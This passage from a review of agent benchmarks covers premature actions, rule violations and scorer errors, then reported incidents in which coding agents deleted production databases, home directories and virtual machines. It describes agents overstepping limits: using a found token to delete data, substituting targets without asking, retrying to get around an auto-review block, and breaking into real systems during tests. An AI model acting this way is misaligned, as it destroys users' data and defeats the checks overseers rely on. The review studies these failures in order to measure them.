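| GPT-4.1 | checked | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | unchecked | 5% | 74% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | checked | 88% | 79% |

The two GPT-5.4 agents have the same success rate, so they would tie on a leaderboard. A company would notice the difference if its payment service charged for every request or locked the account after several errors.

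A rejected call usually changes nothing, however. If the office assistant misspells a file name, the deletion fails and both budgets are still there. If it deletes `budget_2026.xlsx` by mistake, the call still counts as executable, so an assistant that deleted the wrong budget every time without an error would have a fully executable rate of 100%. These measures assess reliability and give very little information about permanent damage. ToolTalk's incorrect action rate comes closer to measuring such damage because, apart from emails and messages, it counts only wrong actions that ran.

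The results on τ³-bench were weaker and illustrate the same problem. Rezaeian and colleagues ran each of 164 airline and shop tasks once per set-up. GPT-5.4 had no rejected calls in 93 to 95% of runs in each of four set-ups, and checking the plan gave no clear benefit. In a separate comparison, allowing up to five rounds of checking added almost three minutes per task and changed the fully executable rate by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

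Yet GPT-5.4 completed only 43 to 51% of the tasks. In the simplest set-up, nine runs contained a rejected call, and two of those succeeded. The reported success rate implies that about 86 of the other 155 runs failed, so more than nine in ten failures involved no rejected call. In those failed runs, the agent did something valid but wrong, left something undone or told the customer the wrong thing. Any permanent damage would have happened there, and first-error depth can't locate it.

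### Whether the evidence supported the action

A valid call with the right result can still be a lucky guess. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent should identify the charge, verify that it is a duplicate and confirm that it qualifies for a refund. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right charge, just as an office assistant may delete `budget_2025.xlsx` without first listing the files.

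Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart homes. In 86 of them, the agent only judges a proposed action. In 175, it should investigate and then not act. Another 131 require one action, and 264 require several. For each action $a$, the benchmark has a hidden list $R(a)$ of facts that the agent must establish first:

$$a \text{ is supported} \iff \text{every } r \in R(a) \text{ is established before } a$$

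Software keeps a record of what the agent has seen and which person, charge or device each fact concerns. Reading that one charge was for $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another charge, even if that was also $49.99. The agent can gather the facts in any order and in different ways.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two kinds of agent software. Overall success ranged from 37.7% to 67.2%. These are the results with each model's usual software, with the last three columns covering the cases that need one action:

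| Model | Judging a proposed action | Success on one-action cases | First action came too early | Success when evidence was complete first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

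In each of the ten combinations, the agents took between 37% and 67% of their first actions before the evidence was complete. They were good at judging actions that someone else proposed, and they nearly always acted correctly once they had the facts. A benchmark that supplies the correct history, or tests only whether a call is right, would not detect that they often act too early.

The result depends on whether the hidden lists are reasonable. If they included pointless checks, a sensible agent that skipped them would look reckless. To test this, researchers on the team who couldn't see the lists worked out what 120 of the cases required. They also reviewed 300 actions from saved runs, and disagreed with the software on three of the 150 it had approved and two of the 150 it had rejected. That is a good result, although outside reviewers would have been more convincing.

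The rate of premature actions measures how often an agent takes a risk, which is worth knowing when an action is permanent. It doesn't show how many of those actions would have harmed anyone, and some were presumably correct.

In a follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 one-action cases, so the agent could no longer establish what it needed. Three agents became less likely to act, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent queried the tool that should have held the missing record, though it may not have looked for that record or may have looked only after acting.

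An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. Surprisingly, the agents acted far less often when the person making the request falsely claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The three agents then acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record.

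Agents showed the same habit in customer-service runs that reached the correct outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on making agents follow company rules, counted the state-changing calls in these runs that lacked an earlier look-up required by the rules. For an ordinary agent, they made up 25.4% of state-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in shop tasks. Guiding the agent through the whole procedure reduced the figures to 15.6% and 34.7%.

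### Rule violations in successful runs

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked whether successful agents had broken any rule. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the company's policy. They found violations in 27 to 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the type of task. The models completed 18 to 58% of tasks in all four tries, but this fell to 2 to 24% when every try also had to be free of violations, and the ranking of the models changed.

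The violations include what the agent said as well as what it did, so misstating a refund policy counts, as does issuing a forbidden refund. GPT-5 also marked its own runs as well as its competitors'. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand, which gives some reassurance. They also found faults in the benchmark, such as contradictory reward signals.

Trivial breaches can account for most of a high violation rate. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding rule violations in saved runs, reports at least one violation in 48 of 58 (83%) perfect-scoring τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. But across all of that model's runs, 449 of 723 violations came from the agent writing to the customer and calling a tool in a single message, a formatting breach that doesn't cause a customer to lose a booking. For irreversible actions, a more useful audit would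 report unauthorised changes separately from bad formatting and inaccurate statements.

### Scoring call quality only after success

Another way to combine the two kinds of marking is to verify the outcome first and look at the calls only if the outcome is right, as Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) do in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* for 145 tasks that use live government services. Their example is a tank that needs 20 units of fuel, where the reference call is `fillTank(amount=20)`. An agent that makes this call and then calls `fillTank(amount=10)` overfills the tank, while one that adds 10 units twice gets the right result without making the reference call.

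For tasks that the agent solves, the call score is the average of correctness and efficiency. Correctness is the share of reference calls that appear anywhere in the run. Efficiency is

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{dup}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right]$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of calls the agent made, $N_{\text{dup}}$ the number of redundant duplicates, and $N_{\text{opt}}$ the number in the best known solution. Efficiency drops to zero if the agent exceeds the task's call limit.

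The agent that overfilled the tank gets no call score, because the outcome is wrong. The agent that added 10 units twice has a correctness of 0. If the second call counts as a duplicate, the agent's efficiency is 0.5 and its call score is 0.25. That score is low for an agent that filled the tank, but the agent still counts as having solved the task.

The call score and the share of tasks solved in one attempt can rank models differently. GPT-5.1 had a call score of 0.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.43, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 46.6% of the tasks in one attempt and GPT-5.1 solved 37.1%. The call score covers only solved tasks, so the two models' scores are averaged over different sets of tasks, and a model that solves only the easy ones may get a higher score.

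Checking the outcome first keeps an agent from earning credit for calls that look correct but overfill the tank. But it also discards the runs that are most informative about permanent mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong record and fails the task gets no call score, just like an agent that fails without changing anything. Kovalenko and Redchych's count of unrequested destructive calls includes failed runs, so it can distinguish these two agents if the deletion was an extra call.

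### When people disagree with the verdict

Human reviewers can correct a scorer that is too strict as well as one that is too lenient. In the largest of these audits, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read 496 complete runs and decide whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks:

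| Benchmark | Tasks | Disagreements | Share | Wrong failures | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 8 | 3 |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | not reported | not reported |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | not reported | not reported |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | not reported | not reported |

τ²-bench and BFCL use fixed rules, while MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench rely on a language model as judge. Neither approach was clearly more accurate, and one agent per benchmark is too few to settle the matter.

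The effect of wrong verdicts on a score depends on their direction as well as their number. Correcting all 11 wrong verdicts on the τ²-bench tasks would add eight passes and remove three, so the score would rise by only 4.5 points even though almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong. For BFCL, 40 corrections could move the score by up to 20 points in either direction or leave it unchanged.

In one wrong pass, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making the return, and the run passed because the expected database was also unchanged. In one wrong failure, a customer was cancelling two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added \$402 and \$306 and replied \$708, but the scorer required \$1,628, which included flights that the customer was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this among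 the shop tasks, although it plainly comes from an airline.)

*Forethought* (2026), a paper on a reasoning method for language models, includes a human review of runs that software had marked as failed. Some had failed only because the model took a different route or added a harmless look-up. Correcting these raised every system's score and changed a few rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the paper's method overtook Claude Opus 4.7 without it. A review of failures alone can only raise scores and can't show how many passes were undeserved.

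These reviews tend to raise scores, while audits of rules and destructive calls lower them, because the reviewers apply different standards. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts judged whether the user's goal was met, so the office assistant that deletes a budget, recreates it and finishes the job could reasonably pass. They also treated some differences in BFCL's final state as irrelevant to the task. That is fair for a stray punctuation mark, but if an unrelated file has disappeared, its owner would want the run to fail even though the file had nothing to do with the task.

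### LiveMCPBench's 19-point range

A language-model judge can add variation of its own. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent and settings. The agent passed 55 tasks (57.9%) in the worst run and 73 (76.8%) in the best, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

For each task, the default scorer has a language model write a list of key points that a good answer should cover, then judge the run against that list. The model writes a new list every time, so the criteria for the same behavior can be stricter in one run than in another. The scorer uses the benchmark's human-written steps only if the model fails to produce a list.

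Even so, the range can't be attributed to the judge alone. The agent also started afresh each time, so its own actions varied. The total variation is strikingly large. If every task were a separate gamble with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which should make the figure smaller. The observed 5.4 points may be partly chance, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate. Alternatively, something such as a temporary tool outage may have affected many tasks in the same run.

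Saving one set of runs and judging it 23 times would isolate the judge's contribution. It would also be safer when the agent has access to anything irreplaceable, because a tester can repeat the judging without executing another call.

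## Irreversible damage by deployed agents

Since late 2025, users of coding agents have reported losing live databases and, in some cases, most of the files on a computer. The 2023 argument for scoring one action depends on the assumptions that an action runs once and that nobody can reset the environment afterwards. In these reports, the damage did come the first time the command ran, but the second assumption often fails, because whether anyone could restore the data depended on backups and permissions as well as on the command.

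### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, says a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, which hosted both. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

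The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when its login details didn't work. Botcrawl, a website that retells Crane's account, reports that the agent then searched files unrelated to the task, found a token (a password for software), and used it to delete the wrong storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, had not realised that it allowed this kind of access.

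The deletion was therefore at least the agent's third action. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Three months of reservations seemed to be lost until Railway recovered the data two days later, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

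PocketOS could have undone the deletion if someone had made it on Railway's website. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another deletion that month, a Railway employee explains that customers had 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through the website, but that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the delay to the API, so if an agent made the same call now, its user would have 48 hours to reverse it.

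When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what caused the call. If the agent's instructions did contain the rule, it was not enough to protect the database.

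### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and users of Codex, the company's programming agent, soon began to report deletions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) describes the case of Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent (an agent working under the main one) ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. The command deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation, and this folder was Shumer's home directory, where a Mac keeps a user's personal files. He stopped it, but most of the files were already gone.

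The software company Hyrax (2026) puts the deletion one hour and 21 minutes into the session. Shumer could not get the files back, according to 鹭羽's (2026) article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*.

The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the model tries to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary folder and then deletes the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happens when the user has given Codex full access, with no sandbox (which confines commands to certain folders) and no auto review (in which a second model checks risky commands).

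OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a default sandbox that restricts file edits to the current project. With those settings, the command that emptied Shumer's home directory would probably have produced only an error message.

Two other developers had backups. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model finished Joey Kudish's task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and passed the wrong path to a sub-agent. Kudish recovered his files.

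Bruno Lemos asked for a small set of test data to try out an app on his own computer. The model produced it but later emptied the tables of a live database. In a screenshot quoted by eWeek, the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". 鹭羽 adds that Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, so he presumably lost at most about an hour of data.

### 48,218 files, September 2026

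TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 470 files per second, a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000 files.

The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it is much weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed the loss by recovering the data. Without the post, it is hard to tell which command did the damage, how late in the run it came, or whether the developer recovered the files.

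### Whether a benchmark would have caught these mistakes

A tester could turn each incident into a benchmark task by copying the data into a simulator and recording a correct solution. The three kinds of marking would then give different results:

| Case | One call compared with a reference | Final state | Count of unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | caught if the test starts after the failed login | caught if the check covers the live database | caught, as one call |
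| Shumer | caught if the test starts at the cleanup | caught if the home directory contains files | missed if the reference also deletes a folder |
| Lemos | caught if the test starts just before the harmful command | caught if the check covers the live database | missed unless running tests counts as destructive |
| 48,218 files | depends on where the command came in the run | caught if the check covers the missing files | depends on whether the task required a deletion |

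A test that scores only the first action would have missed the first three cases, because each agent began with ordinary work. A fixed-history test can start later, but its makers have to know which situation is dangerous. For PocketOS, the history would have to include both the failed login and the forgotten token.

The final-state check works best here, if the simulator contains what a real user could lose. In a test container with an almost empty home directory, Shumer's agent could have run the same command and changed very little. The check would also have to cover more than the task, because an assertion that tested only whether PocketOS's staging login worked could have passed despite the damage.

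Counting destructive calls works for PocketOS, where the correct number of deletions was zero. It works less well when the user wanted something deleted, because the count doesn't depend on the calls' arguments. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder, but it began deleting the whole C: drive and about 700 GB was lost. If one command did this, the count of unrequested calls would be zero, because the user had asked for a deletion.

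In another case, from December 2025, the harmful argument is easy to see. Willison (2025) quotes the command that deleted most of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three folders belong to a project, and `~/` is the home directory. Comparing the command with a reference call would have caught the error before the command ran, but counting calls to `rm` would not have.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an even clearer example from the company's own use of the model. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The agent cleared as many machines as the user had requested, so a count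 by function could again be zero.

The count would probably miss the damage to Lemos's database for another reason. The command ran tests, which is normally harmless and often good practice, but these tests emptied tables and were connected to a live database. A fixed list of destructive functions can't identify such cases unless it also accounts for what each command is connected to.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

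The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI found "a handful" of cases and considers them extremely rare. Five deletions could produce the same news stories whether they occurred in 10,000 sessions or 10 million. Without the number of sessions, nobody outside the company can calculate a deletion rate or compare it with another model's.

Public reports also probably overstate how often the loss is permanent, because someone who restores everything from a backup has less reason to post about it. But a user who never notices a missing file won't report it. Several of the July reports may also involve the same `$HOME` mistake, in which case they are not independent evidence of a general tendency.

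Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. The July incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often the current version deletes a home directory.

### OpenAI's tests for destructive actions

Tests before release can measure how often an agent causes irreversible damage, because the tester knows the total number of runs. OpenAI publishes some of these results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks.

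The first version of its destructive-actions test came from a problem with Codex models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent that finds an unexpected change might run `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to files that the version-control system Git is tracking.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. A test measured whether models preserved such edits and avoided destructive actions. OpenAI used the test again a month later in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an additional instruction to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

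By July 2026, the test also measured whether the model completed the task correctly:

| System card | Model | Avoided destruction | Avoided destruction and solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | not reported |
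| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The rise from 0.66 to 0.88 is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6, and the July test used changes placed in the environment specifically to cause trouble.

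The second score gives no credit for doing nothing, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on it at 0.44 even though Sol is worse at avoiding destruction. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol destroyed something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%.

Even a perfect score would not have ruled out the July incidents, because the test covers a user's changes in the agent's workspace, whereas Shumer lost a home directory and Lemos lost the contents of a live database.

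In a second method from the July card, OpenAI took partial runs from its employees' use of Codex, had the new model continue them, and used a monitor to grade misbehavior from 0 to 4. Another model simulated the tools' replies, so deletions in the test had no real effect. Evaluators can therefore test decisions late in a long run without repeating the run on a live system.

In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the absolute rates were low. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The simulation was fairly realistic, since a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

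OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test in simulated workplaces, with email, project management and sales software. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each can be done safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. These are the percentages of bad outcomes:

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
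|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The models may have made permanent mistakes despite the zeros. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases with the policy in place, and a payment or a message can be at least as hard to undo as a deletion.

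The policy helped Sol a great deal, unlike the warning labels in CAREFUL-Bench, probably because OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy.

Auto review was one of the protections missing in the typical July incident, but Sol didn't always accept its refusals. In a test that began just after auto review had blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did.

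### Tests that affected real systems

Test runs can do damage outside the simulator, and restoring the simulator does not undo it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had connected the supposed simulation to the internet. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports similar break-ins during tests by OpenAI and Meta.
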